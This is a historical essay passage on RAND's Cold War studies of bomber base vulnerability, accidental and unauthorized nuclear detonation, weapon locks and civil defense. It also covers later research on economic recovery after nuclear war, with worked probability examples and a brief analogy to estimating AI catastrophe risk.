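The aircraft that escaped might still have been unable to retaliate. Many would have taken off without a full crew, a working bombing system or enough fuel. They would then have had to find an airfield, collect what they lacked and perhaps meet a tanker while a second Soviet wave attacked the places where they might land. R-290 therefore treated survival as a sequence of steps in which the bombers had to get warning, take off, land elsewhere, regroup and reach their targets. Failure at any step could leave the United States without a second strike.

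These calculations contradicted some reassuring war games. In games played even at the highest levels, a Soviet attack usually devastated the United States but left SAC able to hit back. RAND objected that the organizers had often fixed SAC's warning time in advance instead of letting the Soviet player try to reduce it. They had also sent the attackers straight at American defenses, which a sensible enemy would go around.

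RAND also warned against relying on spies or signs of Soviet preparation. Such signs would be ambiguous, and the Soviet Union could hide them among routine exercises. The report cited Roberta Wohlstetter's then-unpublished history of Pearl Harbor to show the danger of assuming that an enemy would find an attack too risky. In November 1941, an American Army staff conference had thought an attack too risky for Japan. Japanese planners had been debating since April whether their chances were 60–40 or 40–60, and most of them expected the worse odds but decided to go ahead.

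RAND's planners deliberately looked for attacks that would work, so the table does not show that a Soviet attack was likely. They said they did not think one was imminent. They used generous assumptions about American defenses, and for Soviet strength they generally stayed at or below Air Force intelligence estimates. This was cautious, but it meant that the Air Force, the study's sponsor, supplied some of the most important numbers used to assess its own vulnerability.

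### The $3.4 billion program

RAND recommended about fifty measures. The main ones were to extend the radar network south, move SAC's bases inside it, speed up the decision to evacuate, prepare spare airfields, and build shelters strong enough to protect bombers from missiles that landed some distance away. In its first study, RAND had considered shelters inadequate. It now favored them because the first Soviet missiles would probably be inaccurate, though it still expected crews to fly their planes away before any Soviet bombers arrived.

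RAND put the cost at $3.4 billion over six years, about 5 percent of what the country planned to spend on SAC and its defense. The first year required only about $60 million, mostly for research, design and negotiations over radar sites.

The analysts also compared other ways to spend the same $3.4 billion. It would have bought 90 more B-52 bombers and 60 tankers. If none of the force was on alert, the bombers that survived a combined missile and bomber attack could then have destroyed at most about 8 percent of the Soviet urban targets, compared with 85 percent under RAND's program. Spending the money to keep more aircraft in the air would have raised the share aloft only from 4 percent to 9 percent.

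That measure of success was grim. RAND assumed that most Soviet bombers and missiles would have left their bases before the Americans retaliated, so deterrence had to depend mainly on the threat to Soviet cities. The report mentioned in parentheses that fallout from heavy attacks on SAC would kill millions of people in American cities.

### "The Delicate Balance of Terror"

RAND restricted R-290 to authorized readers, but Wohlstetter took its central argument to the public. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* appeared as a RAND paper in November 1958, and *Foreign Affairs* published a shorter version in January 1959.

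Wohlstetter set out his six requirements for a second strike and also criticized the United States for responding to Soviet progress by building more or better bombers and rockets. He called this "confusing deterrence with matching or exceeding the enemy's ability to strike first". An obsolete aircraft with a single old atomic bomb could destroy many modern aircraft on the ground. R-290, a secret report, had made almost the same point two years earlier. Wohlstetter could publish the reasoning, but readers without access to secret reports could not check it against RAND's simulated attacks.

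Some Air Force readers thought Wohlstetter was arguing for retreat to a "fortress America". In *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, a reply to a General Smith published in Air & Space Forces Magazine, he called overseas bases "indispensable". His article had examined only their use in supporting the deterrent force, and he had said at the time that they had other military, political and economic roles.

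Others welcomed the argument. An article in the same magazine, which belongs to the Air Force Association, cited Wohlstetter in support of a deterrent that was "overwhelming — not marginal". He did want a force that could survive a first strike, but he had also warned that a larger force might not survive any better. A call for overwhelming strength could easily lead readers to overlook that warning.

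### An unwelcome finding, or a useful one?

The basing study can be read as a success for independent research. The Air Force asked a narrow question, and RAND told it that under its plan it could lose most of its bombers before they took off. The Air Force disputed the answer but kept paying for the work. It commissioned a second phase, which was more alarming, gave the researchers access to bases and intelligence, and let Wohlstetter publish the general argument. Vandenberg had also asked for the results sooner.

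But the finding was also useful to the Air Force. RAND did not suggest that bombers were obsolete. R-290 took no position on the best size for the force but advised against shrinking it to pay for protection. An officer could therefore cite the report to Congress as a reason to spend another $3.4 billion. The report also found that aircraft carriers within range of the Soviet Union were no more likely to survive a surprise attack than bases on land, which would have been welcome in a service that competed with the Navy.

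Both readings fit the evidence, because some officers' interests differed from those of the Air Force as a whole. The study was unwelcome to officers who had to give up a plan they had built, but useful to a service that wanted its bombers to remain the country's main deterrent. It shows that RAND could change the question and tell its sponsor that a central plan was dangerous. It is weaker evidence that RAND could have recommended something that would have taken away some of the Air Force's money or mission, such as relying on another service's weapons or buying fewer bombers.

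Hounshell warns that well-known books by Bruce Smith, Fred Kaplan and Gregg Herken interpret RAND largely through the basing study, and that a later history of think tanks took the same emphasis from them. He agrees that the study was highly influential in RAND's success in the 1950s, but says that it conveys only a tiny fraction of RAND's work. Historians had good reason to pick this study, because it had a clear question, a forceful author and a memorable result. Warnings that the Air Force ignored, or that researchers never wrote down, are much less likely to become famous.

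## How did RAND estimate the risk of an accident that had never happened?

By 1958 the United States had owned nuclear weapons for thirteen years, and none had gone off by mistake. In the basing study, RAND could work from possible Soviet attacks, but to study accidents it had no enemy plan to work from and no past cases to count. Researchers trying to estimate the odds of an AI catastrophe have much the same problem.

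RAND's main study of the problem was research memorandum RM-2251, dated 15 October 1958. Its author, Fred Charles Iklé, worked for Project RAND, so the Air Force was supporting research into whether its own crews might set off a bomb. In the catalogue entry *Ikle (RAND), “On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation”*, Wellerstein (2018) calls the memorandum a key document in the history of American nuclear safety.

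The memorandum's title refers to two dangers, accidental and unauthorized detonation. A detonation is accidental if it results from a crash, a fire, a faulty circuit or a mistake, and unauthorized if somebody causes it on purpose without an order. Stevens (2001) writes in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* that Iklé was mainly concerned with unauthorized detonation. Stevens was an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that designed the electrical parts of American nuclear weapons, and wrote his history for internal use there.

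The risk of an unauthorized detonation is harder to estimate. Engineers can drop or burn a bomb and see which circuits close, but they cannot test a disturbed or disloyal airman the same way, and he may also look for the weakest safeguard. In *Accidental War*, an essay from the early 1960s, Goldstein and Miller objected that nobody could put a number on human error at all.

Iklé recommended precautions without waiting for a precise estimate of the risk. He proposed locks on the weapons and more use of environmental sensors, which keep a warhead's circuits open until they detect the forces of a real launch or fall. He also wanted closer control over the people in critical positions.

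### What the record contained

Carl Carlson of Sandia, who was in contact with Iklé, reviewed past accidents for a parallel study by the weapons laboratories. According to Stevens, he found little data and no deep understanding of what had happened in each case. Sandia's engineers also had no reliable way to hear about new accidents.

Much of the clean record also came from older bombs that were being replaced, which made it weak evidence about the new ones. Early bombs kept their nuclear material in a separate capsule, according to the Department of Defense's official list of accidents. If a bomber crashed without the capsule aboard, the bomb's conventional explosive could detonate but could not cause a nuclear explosion. In 1957 the military began to receive "sealed-pit" weapons, which had the nuclear material permanently inside.

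The Air Force was also changing how it kept its bombs. SAC had begun to keep some of its bombers on the ground fueled and loaded around the clock. Some of these carried older bombs with the capsules already in the mechanism that would insert them in flight. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made the weapons, learned of this only when the capsules' heat caused reliability problems. Until then, its experts had been judging the safety of the arsenal without knowing how the Air Force was using it.

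In 1955 an Army office proposed limits on the acceptable risk of an accidental explosion, set at 1 in 100,000 a year for a hydrogen bomb and 1 in 125 a year for an atomic bomb. Hellman's *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report* explains, but does not endorse, the reasoning that accidents should kill no more Americans in an average year than natural disasters such as hurricanes and earthquakes. A risk of 1 in 125 a year means about a one-in-three chance of at least one explosion in fifty years. Such limits describe the risk officials would tolerate, which may be far from the actual risk.

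### What a clean record can rule out

If there is the same small chance, p, of an accident every time a crew handles a weapon, and each handling is independent of the others, then the chance of n handlings without an accident is (1 − p)^n.

If p were high, a long record without accidents would be very unlikely. Statisticians often calculate the value of p that would have given the clean record only a 5 percent chance, and call it the 95 percent upper limit on the accident rate. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives approximately 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

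With 10,000 safe handlings, the limit is 3/10,000, or 0.0003 per handling. If the true rate were that high, another 100,000 handlings would produce about 30 accidents on average. That figure is not a forecast, because the same record is also compatible with one accident in a billion handlings, or with none ever. But it shows that 10,000 safe handlings are weak evidence that a much larger number would be safe.

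By the same arithmetic, checking the Army's limits by experience would have taken a very long time. The country would have needed about 375 years without an accidental atomic explosion to support a yearly risk below 1 in 125 at this level of confidence, and 300,000 years for the hydrogen bomb. *What Are the Odds* (2013), an article on the probability of nuclear war, calls classical statistical methods "woefully inadequate" when data are so limited and uses Bayesian reasoning instead.

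### Starting from a belief and revising it

RAND used Bayes' rule to assess the likelihood of a nuclear accident, according to Sharon McGrayne's popular history of the rule, which *A History of Bayes' Theorem* summarizes. Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a belief with new evidence. Before looking at the record, the analyst states how likely each possible accident rate seems, which is called the "prior". The analyst then gives more weight to the rates that would make the observed record likely.

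In an example with invented numbers, an officer is 90 percent sure that the accident rate is one in ten million handlings, and he gives a 10 percent chance to a rate of one in ten thousand. Then 10,000 handlings pass without an accident. That record was almost certain at the lower rate but had only about a 37 percent chance at the higher one. Bayes' rule therefore cuts the officer's belief in the higher rate from 10 percent to about 4 percent.

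The risk is less reassuring over the next 100,000 handlings. At least one accident is practically certain at the higher rate, and the chance is about 1 percent at the lower rate. Weighting these by how likely he thinks each rate is, he gets an overall chance of about 5 percent. The same calculation gives about 28 percent for an officer who started with 50 percent on each rate.

Neither officer can treat the clean record as proof of safety, and both can see that the risk grows with the number of future handlings. The method doesn't work for someone who starts by giving an accident a probability of zero, because the evidence multiplies that starting probability and the result is still zero.

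The gap between 5 and 28 percent comes entirely from the officers' different priors, and this dependence on the prior is the main objection to using Bayes' rule here. The two officers would soon agree if they had thousands of accidents to learn from, but with none, their answers depend heavily on what each believed beforehand. A sponsor or an analyst can choose a comforting prior without making any mistake in the arithmetic. But they have to write that assumption down to do the calculation, so a colleague can challenge it.

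Close calls can provide a better prior. Bennett's *Historical Case Study* combines them with Bayesian logic and lists thirteen cases that came close to an accidental or unauthorized detonation. If bombers crash three times a year, and engineers believe that one crash in a thousand would set off a bomb, the yearly risk of a detonation is about 0.3 percent. The crash rate comes from records, and tests can at least inform the estimate of how often a crash would set off a bomb.

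But close calls can be interpreted in opposite ways. Goldstein and Miller described one group of readers who were almost complacent because the military had developed fail-safe techniques, and another who pointed to about fifty known weapon failures. Each failure without a nuclear explosion is evidence that some safeguard worked, but also that something went wrong badly enough to need it. There has been no accidental nuclear explosion since, as Rowan (2015) notes in *A Perfect Record*, and the evidence from close calls remains ambiguous.

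### When safeguards fail together

The weakest assumption in these calculations is that failures are independent. Suppose a bomb has two switches, and in a crash each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of closing when it should not. If the failures are independent, both switches will close in one crash in a million. But if one crash in 10,000 starts a fire that melts the insulation around both switches and makes them both fail, a double failure is about a hundred times as likely.

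American safety engineers faced this problem in January 1961, when a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed at Goldsboro, North Carolina. *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, Weaver's Sandia paper on nuclear safety, uses the crash as an example of one event defeating a safeguard. The title refers to a later American standard, that a weapon in an accident should have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion. Nobody could confirm that figure from accident records, because doing so would take about three million accidents without a nuclear explosion.

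Handlings are not independent either, because crews share the same training, manuals and equipment. A flaw in any of these is present at every base. Carlson's study found one in the control box that almost every bomber used to arm its bombs. Two simple switch movements were enough to arm a bomb, and if a bomb armed itself, the crew could not make it safe without reactivating a power switch. Ten thousand uneventful flights with that box would have given little evidence of what would happen when a tired man reached for the wrong switch.

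Sandia calculated failure probabilities for the electrical systems of new weapons. But the military groups that judged whole weapon systems, including their crews and procedures, relied on qualitative judgment, and over the years they essentially stopped using probabilities. They asked instead whether "positive measures" blocked each route to a detonation. This avoided relying on a doubtful number, but it meant the groups could no longer say how much risk was left.

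### Bombers that turn back

An accidental nuclear explosion could destroy a city, and it would do far more harm if leaders mistook it for an attack and retaliated. RAND's *The Aftermath of a Single Nuclear Detonation by Accident or Sabotage* examined the political and military consequences of such an explosion, including one that an enemy had disguised as an American accident. In 1960 Thomas Schelling, an economist who had worked at RAND, discussed false alarms and deliberate mischief in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine. He favored forces that did not have to react at once.

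The bombers in the basing study had to take off as soon as a warning came, and Wohlstetter proposed a way to launch them without committing the country to war. Prasad and Schneider describe it as a fail-safe mechanism in which bombers needed confirmation of their attack at several checkpoints. Time reported that in SAC's version, crews that took off in an alert could not fly past a set point without a coded follow-up order, and could arm their weapons only beyond that point.

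Suppose SAC launches 100 bombers on a false alarm and each has a 1 percent chance of missing a radio message. If the crews have orders to attack unless recalled, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one bomber will miss the recall and fly on to its target. Under positive control, crews have orders to return unless told to attack, so a bomber that misses a message turns back.

A bomber with a broken radio would also turn back in a real war, so positive control weakens retaliation somewhat in return for safety. It does not protect against a mistaken order that reaches the crew or a crew that decides to attack on its own, and it cannot bring back a ballistic missile.

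The engineering principle was much older than RAND, and Time compared it to the "dead man's throttle" on a train, which applies the brakes if the driver lets go. Prasad and Schneider credit Wohlstetter with proposing it for bombers. They say he went around General LeMay, who was resisting the basing study, to reach the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In 1980, a faulty computer chip produced a false warning of a Soviet attack. Prasad and Schneider argue that the mechanism proved its value then, but nobody ordered a retaliatory attack that day, so the mechanism did not have to stop one.

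### Who put locks on the weapons?

Iklé recalled that his study got quick results. Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* (2005) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that American weapons had no safety locks until 1957 and that one airman might sometimes have had access to a weapon alone. His study recommended coded locks and two people at all critical controls. By his account, RAND sent him to brief the Pentagon, and when LeMay heard of the study, he ordered the Air Force to carry out every recommendation.

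LeMay may well have given such orders, but Stevens's chronology shows that others were already working on nuclear safety. Early in 1957 Donald Quarles, the Secretary of the Air Force and a former president of Sandia, became worried about the new sealed-pit weapons. A board of officers examined fourteen weapon projects and made eighteen recommendations by 25 March. Within two months the Air Force had set up the first American organization devoted to nuclear safety. Stevens traces the thinking behind the two-man rule to one of its members, Lieutenant Colonel John Rawlings, who saw that hardware could not make weapons safe enough without disciplined crews.

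The Air Force group had recognized the danger of sabotage by January 1958, nine months before Iklé's memorandum. It warned that anyone who knew a warhead's circuits could detonate it with "a handful of equipment, a little time, and the intent". The group proposed relying on guards and fences. Bob Peurifoy, a Sandia engineer, objected and had a motion sensor fitted into the warhead, so that its arming circuit would stay open until the missile was in flight.

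Iklé's clearest claim to originality is a phrase in his memorandum, "some form of lock sealed inside the warhead". Stevens thinks it may be the first description of what became the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that blocks arming until somebody enters the right code. He also partly credits Iklé's work for the formal program that screens people in critical jobs. Citizendium's *Permissive Action Link* is more cautious about the lock, noting that Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy claimed the idea as its own. It says there is evidence that Iklé had the idea first, but that he did not push it through the government.

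A different worry, about American control of nuclear weapons in Europe, brought that about. In 1960 the United States was placing more of these weapons there, some of them with allied forces. Members of the Joint Committee toured the sites that December and criticized the arrangements for keeping the weapons in American hands. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, traveled with them as scientific adviser. Earlier that year, Sandia's engineers had briefed him on a switch, invented by their colleague Don Wilkes, that closed only after receiving a particular series of electrical pulses. Agnew realized the switch could address the committee's criticism. Citizendium's account gives a larger role to the Livermore laboratory, where engineers built a prototype and showed it to officers in Washington that autumn.

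Three committees studied the matter in 1961 and 1962, and some members thought guards were enough without locks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed and regarded custody and control as satisfactory, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*. The Chiefs distrusted any device that might let somebody bypass the chain of command. Even supporters of the locks accepted that a commander with the code could still fire too early.

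Kennedy settled the argument on 6 June 1962, when he committed the government in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) to buying the devices for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied troops would use them. Stevens puts the extra appropriation at $23 million. The order did not cover the weapons SAC kept in the United States, where Iklé's lone airman was more likely to be.

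RAND therefore deserves credit for analyzing the risk early, and probably for the first written proposal of a lock inside the warhead. Sandia and the other laboratories made the lock work, the Joint Committee gave politicians a reason to want it, and Kennedy funded it and made it policy. No evidence suggests that any of them acted because of a calculated probability. Iklé's argument that one person could set off a bomb was persuasive without a numerical estimate.

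The Air Force's reaction was mixed. Its safety group endorsed the motion sensors when the Army would not, and had completed about seventy studies or reviews by June 1960. That month, the Defense Department extended the group's methods to the other services. One of the department's new rules required positive measures against deliberate, unauthorized use, the danger that had worried Iklé most. But the services had at first refused to pay for a safer version of the bombers' arming switch. SAC's aircraft received it in 1958, and in 1959 they got a second switch that required another crew member to confirm the intent to release a bomb.

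Pride was involved as well as money. Sandia's staff had nicknamed the motion sensors "goofproofers", which the National Security Archive describes as insensitive in its introduction to Stevens's history. One Sandia manager was told bluntly that the Air Force had no "goof-off" personnel. Officers also insisted on changing "prescribed" to "permissive" in the lock's original name, "prescribed action link". Some of them continued to resent the civilians who had imposed the lock, and early trouble with its batteries gave them grounds for complaint.

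## Who paid for the study of surviving a nuclear war, and what did it find?

RAND paid for its 1958 study of how Americans might survive a nuclear war itself. Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist who carried out the study with several colleagues, described it in *How Many Can Be Saved* (1959) as "privately financed by The RAND Corporation". The Air Force had paid for the studies of bases and accidents, which were about its own bombers and bombs. *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958), known as R-322, covered shelters, long-term fallout (the radioactive dust that settles after a nuclear explosion), economic recovery, and how civil defense would fit with the rest of national defense.

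### Where the private money came from

RAND's online catalogue attributes the support to discretionary funds, which RAND could spend on questions of its own choice. It lists the possible sources as gifts from donors, fees earned on research for clients, or independent research money from the Department of Defense. The same sentence appears under another of Kahn's reports from 1958, so it is probably standard wording and not a record of this study's funding.

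The Air Force was RAND's largest client, so if fees paid for the study, much of the money probably came from the Air Force, though RAND was free to spend it as it liked. Research money from the Pentagon would be harder to call private than those fees. Kahn's statement is the better evidence, because he had worked on the study and was writing within about a year of it.

The Air Force might not have paid for the study because civil defense was hard to fit into Project RAND's mandate to study air warfare. Civil defense also wasn't the Air Force's job, since a 1950 law gave the main responsibility to the states and their cities, and the rest to the federal government. The Air Force may also have wanted to protect its money for bombers, which shelters would have competed for. But there is no evidence that RAND asked the Air Force to pay, or that the Air Force refused.

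### A "limited catastrophe"

RAND began the study believing that civil defense, if it could work, might reduce the harm of a nuclear attack and, if the United States won the war, give the nation a reasonable chance of surviving. It might also increase American "freedom of action" in peacetime foreign policy, because a government that could protect its people would be harder to intimidate. This second aim later became a large part of the argument over the research.

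Kahn's article presented the main conclusion to the public. It argued that an all-out war would be a catastrophe, in some ways an unprecedented one, but "a limited catastrophe", and that the limits might depend heavily on what the country did beforehand. Kahn thought that with feasible military and non-military defenses, the United States could come close to preserving "a reasonable semblance of our prewar society". Most people believed instead that such a war would annihilate both sides and that nobody could do anything about it.

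Kahn said this claim depended on military defenses as well as shelters, and on the government preparing in time. He was confident of it for only the next ten or fifteen years, though he thought it might hold for much longer. On their own, the words "limited catastrophe" sound more optimistic than his full claim.

Kahn wanted to start with fairly cheap measures. His companion memorandum, *Some Specific Suggestions for Achieving Early Non-Military Defense Capabilities* (Kahn, 1958, RM-2206), proposed that the government start a program costing around $500 million to provide some protection early and begin work on longer programs. In its secret 1956 report, RAND had asked for $3.4 billion, nearly seven times as much, to protect the Strategic Air Command.

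Groups outside RAND also raised the subject. In 1957 the Gaither report, a secret report to the government, stressed civil defense, and in 1958 a panel of the Rockefeller Brothers Fund publicly recommended a program of fallout shelters. Both groups thought blast shelters, which are much harder to build, deserved careful study.

### Deaths and years of recovery

Kahn's book *On Thermonuclear War* came out in 1960 and made him famous. It grew out of twelve hours of lectures at Princeton and sold 30,000 copies, according to John Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010), a digest from the Hudson Institute, which Kahn co-founded. The book introduced the public to questions that few people outside the government and its advisers had discussed.

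One of its tables estimates how many years the economy would need to recover from different numbers of American deaths, and the recovery time rises with the death toll. Kahn wanted readers to see that some postwar worlds would be much worse than others. He thought the public in the early 1950s had found it hard to distinguish a war that killed 2 million people from one that killed 100 million. Someone who regards both as the end of the world has no reason to spend money on reducing the death toll from 100 million to 2 million.

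The table is based on the assumptions that recovery always comes eventually, however many people die, and that the number of deaths is a fair guide to everything else the war destroys. But two attacks could kill the same number of people and leave very different economies behind if only one of them destroyed the oil refineries.

Kahn had a precedent for rapid recovery in the Soviet Union. It lost a third of its wealth in the Second World War, and the Germans occupied an area with 40 percent of its people and industry, yet it rebuilt in six years. This is good evidence that a society can survive enormous losses. But most Soviet industry lay outside the occupied area, and the government never stopped working. A nuclear attack on all the large cities at once might leave neither a safe region nor a government able to direct the rebuilding.

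Kahn knew that such numbers were uncertain. He wrote that the results of attacks "are not really mathematically predictable", and that he had taken care to use words such as "might" and "about". He defended using numbers anyway, arguing that people cannot communicate even an intuition accurately without them. This is a fair reason to put a guess into figures, since critics can then dispute it, but it doesn't make the figures any better founded.

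### Winter's viability problem

Recovery would begin only if the survivors could keep going long enough to rebuild. In *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War* (1963), RAND economist Sidney Winter examined the conditions under which they could. He defined the task as creating an economy that could support the population, maintain its buildings and machines, and meet other urgent national needs. He accepted only permanent solutions.

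After an attack, survivors would live partly on stored food, fuel and goods, and would have to get production going before these ran out. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that they need 100 units of essentials a month and have 600 in store. Farms and factories produce 40 units in the first month and 5 more in each month after that. The shortfall is 60 units in the first month and 55 in the second, and it disappears in the thirteenth. The shortfalls total 390 units, so the stores last.

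If production grows by only 2.5 units a month, the shortfall adds up to 750 units before production catches up. The stores run out in the fourteenth month, when the economy is still producing less than three-quarters of what people need. Hungry people work less, so production may then start to fall.

Winter's insistence on permanence matters because machines wear out. Suppose production again grows by 5 units a month, but replacing worn-out equipment takes another 20 units a month. The total shortfall rises from 390 to 680 units, and the stores run out in the eleventh month. The survivors could put off replacing equipment and seem to be recovering, but they would be using up the machines they depended on.

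Shelters could make this race harder to win. If they saved a quarter more people but no more factories or farms, the survivors would need 125 units a month. Even without any repairs, the shortfall would then be 765 units. The extra survivors could work, but that would help only if production lacked workers rather than fuel or machinery. A shelter program therefore also needs stockpiles. Jack Greene of the federal Office of Civil Defense made this point at a 1967 conference, calling it "patently futile" to save people from an attack only to lose them to starvation or disease. The conference papers appeared in the National Academy of Sciences' *Postattack Recovery from Nuclear War* (1968).

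Winter worked out the limits that surviving resources and technology would place on production after a war, whatever the government did, rather than predicting what would happen. An economy that was not viable within those limits would fail, and even one that was viable on paper might collapse because nobody could organize it. He also tentatively judged how large an attack would make viability unlikely without preparation. Unlike Kahn's table, his study allowed for a war after which the economy would never recover.

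### Did the Air Force pay after all?

The Air Force very probably paid for Winter's memorandum, because its number, RM-3436-PR, ends with the suffix for Project RAND. An earlier study by Jack Hirshleifer, another RAND economist who worked on recovery, has the same suffix (RM-3079-PR). A statement naming the contract would be stronger evidence than the suffix. The two reports from 1958 have no suffix, but this is not evidence either way, because the memorandum on accidental detonation that Fred Iklé wrote for Project RAND that year did not have one either.

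This suggests that the Air Force did not leave the study of civilian survival to others. It apparently did not pay for R-322, but within five years it seems to have been paying for a more technical study of the same subject. The work RAND funded itself may have led the Air Force to support more, but that is a guess. The Air Force could have become interested for other reasons, such as the growth of the Soviet missile force. If the guess is right, a small private fund can have a larger effect than its share of the budget suggests.

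Hirshleifer (1965), in *Economic Recovery*, was more hopeful than Winter. He compared the resources that would remain with what the survivors would need, and asked whether the survivors could use them successfully. He expected a period of privation, but concluded that history did not justify pessimism about eventual recovery. This was one of RAND's personal papers, so its number does not show who paid for the work.

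Past disasters support Hirshleifer's conclusion less than they seem to, because people recovering from them could usually get food, machinery and skilled help from places the disaster had not reached. The conclusion may be right for a war that leaves such places untouched, but it tells us much less about one that does not.

### The condition about management

By 1967 the government was paying for a good deal of this research, and Greene's conference brought much of it together. The speakers, including Winter, gave 36 papers. They worked from two imaginary attacks, one of 445 weapons totaling almost 2,000 megatons (one megaton equals a million tons of TNT) and one of 800 weapons totaling about 3,500. One of the planners explained that most older unclassified exercises had used attacks so light that they were "misleadingly unrealistic".

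Even so, the organizers reported a consensus that crippling problems with food, health or ecology were unlikely. The economy could recover fairly quickly, "provided there were no management problems". The researchers were most confident about the problems they could calculate. The same summary described management, motivation and behavior as probably the most serious problems, and the ones about which the speakers were least optimistic.

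*Recovery from Nuclear Attack* (Greene, Stokley and Christian, 1979) reports that the federal civil defense agency spent more than $17 million on contract research into recovery between 1963 and 1973. The agency's library held 369 reports from this work. Of these, 101 were about radiation and fallout and 83 were about protecting people from them, together almost exactly half. The agency filed its social and psychological studies separately, so these figures slightly overstate the emphasis on radiation. But Greene, Stokley and Christian still thought that human behavior, political disorganization and restarting the economy had received relatively little attention.

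They concluded that years of research had not revealed "any single factor that would preclude recovery", but that nobody could prove the nation would recover. The first conclusion does not rule out a combination of factors preventing recovery. A country might cope with a fuel shortage, an epidemic or a breakdown of government on its own, but fail if they happened together. Engineers had met the same problem with the safety switches on bombs, where one fire could defeat several safeguards.

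*Global Nuclear Effects* (Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams, 2025), a review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, counts more than 30 studies from the 1950s to the 1980s on the economic effects of nuclear war. Most were optimistic. In 1973, for example, the economists Dresch and Baum found that national output could return to 80 percent of its pre-attack level within nine years of a 500-megaton attack. But most of the optimistic studies assumed that property rights, laws and markets would still work. Their definitions of recovery also ranged from a return to the old level of output to a functioning society, which makes their timetables hard to compare.

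### What Congress's advisers added

In 1979 the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations got its own account from the Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory office of Congress. That report, *The Effects of Nuclear War*, found in all its cases that a nuclear war "would be a catastrophe". Even a limited attack could kill people and damage the economy on a scale that Americans had never experienced.

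In *The Effects of Nuclear War*, the Office included executive branch estimates of how much the death toll could depend on what people did before an attack. In one set, an attack on the population as well as on military and economic targets would have killed 60 to 88 percent of Americans if they stayed where they were, and 47 to 51 percent if they evacuated first. This supports Kahn's claim that preparation could save a great many lives, though about half the country would still have died.

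One of the Office's cases, a Soviet attack on American oil refineries, shows why Kahn's table was too simple. Ten missiles, each carrying several warheads, would destroy about two-thirds of the country's refining capacity. *The Effects of Nuclear War* explains that running the surviving refineries harder would raise their output by only about 4 percent, and that replacing the lost ones would take years. Farms and railroads would get fuel first. Most other workers and factories would survive, but many would be idle because they depended on cars, trucks or petroleum products.

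The Office compared this to the Depression years of 1929 to 1933, when workers and factories were also idle. Contracts, prices and credit would lose much of their meaning, because they depend on what producers and consumers expect of one another. The Office still thought the economy would eventually recover from this attack, and that the government could in principle organize the recovery, as it had organized industry in the world wars.

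It was less sure about attacks that also spread heavy fallout over farmland. An attack in January might do little direct harm to crops, but fallout on young plants could kill them. In *The Effects of Nuclear War*, the Office judged that questions about how quickly recovery would come, and whether real recovery was even possible, "seem to be beyond calculation".

Greene and colleagues, working for the civil defense agency, compared their own review with the Office's study, one from another congressional committee and one for the Defense Nuclear Agency. They found that the four studies, despite their different sponsors, agreed closely on what was known, unknown and probably unknowable, and differed mostly in which of these they emphasized.

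*Nuclear Crash*, a 1987 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, modeled how a shortage in one industry spreads to others. By Stoutland and colleagues' account, one of its simulated attacks used 240 weapons, less than 1 percent of the American arsenal, against the country's energy industry. Most of the population would die of starvation, and the survivors would live at a "near-medieval" level for decades. Kahn's table linked more deaths to a slower recovery, but in this study most of the deaths happen because the recovery fails. None of these economic models included the fires and climate cooling that a large attack might cause, which could make the outcome worse.

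### Did the research make war look manageable?

Critics thought that studies of survival had made nuclear war seem less terrible than it would be, and that this was itself dangerous. *The Social and Economic Effects of Nuclear War* (1982), from the Cato Institute, argued that the true damage to society "has been greatly understated". It said recovery might take 40 or 50 years, if it was possible at all. It also argued that if a modern economy is so fragile, fewer weapons are enough to deter an attack, and a plan to fight a "limited" nuclear war may not be workable.

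R-322 gives the critics some support. One of its aims was to give the United States more freedom of action, and a government that expects its people to survive may use that freedom to take larger risks. Kahn wrote about threatening nuclear war to deter very provocative acts other than an attack on the United States. Such a threat is more believable from a country with shelters. A Soviet leader might also see a large shelter program as preparation for a first strike.

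Careless remarks made the worry worse. The *New York Times*' report on *Nuclear Crash* quoted a Pentagon official who thought the country could recover from an all-out war in two to four years. "If there are enough shovels to go around," he said, "everybody's going to make it." The remark was flippant, but his estimate was close to what some of the research had found. Stoutland and colleagues describe the most comprehensive review of the time, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory carried out for the Federal Emergency Management Agency. It covered the literature up to 1987 and concluded that recovery could take only a few years, even after large-scale nuclear exchanges.

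Kahn replied that refusing to think about nuclear war does not prevent it. He feared a cataclysm by 2000, perhaps as early as 1965, if people did not think more clearly. He asked whether only an insane man would start such a war, or whether a sane leader might one day see it as the least bad choice left. In that case, the horror of nuclear war alone would not protect anyone. He also did not want the United States to look reckless. He warned that threatening general war over minor provocations would be "too dangerous to be lived with" if others believed the threat, and would not protect anyone if they didn't.

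This is a good answer to people who wanted nobody to study survival, but not to the Cato study or *Nuclear Crash*, which examined the same question and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They disagreed with Kahn over what to assume about banks, fuel, government and human behavior. None of these studies tested whether a belief in survival makes leaders more reckless.

### Kahn's new sponsor

Kahn left RAND about a year after he wrote the book, according to WordDisk's *On Thermonuclear War*, and helped found the Hudson Institute, a policy research organization in New York State. At Hudson he co-wrote *Changing Prospects, Missions and Roles for Civil Defense* (Brown, Gastil and colleagues, 1965) under a contract from the Office of Civil Defense, then part of the Department of the Army. The Office reviewed the report and approved it for publication, with a notice that approval did not necessarily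 mean agreement.

The report moved away from the surprise attack that had dominated RAND's work on bases. By then the United States expected to have 1,000 to 1,500 Minuteman missiles on land and 500 to 700 Polaris missiles on submarines, and a Soviet first strike could not destroy most of them. In many war games the Soviet player did not try. The authors thought the chance of a deliberate, large-scale Soviet attack had become "very small indeed". They thought a war was more likely to grow out of an intense crisis, with hours, days or weeks of warning, and to begin with limited attacks.

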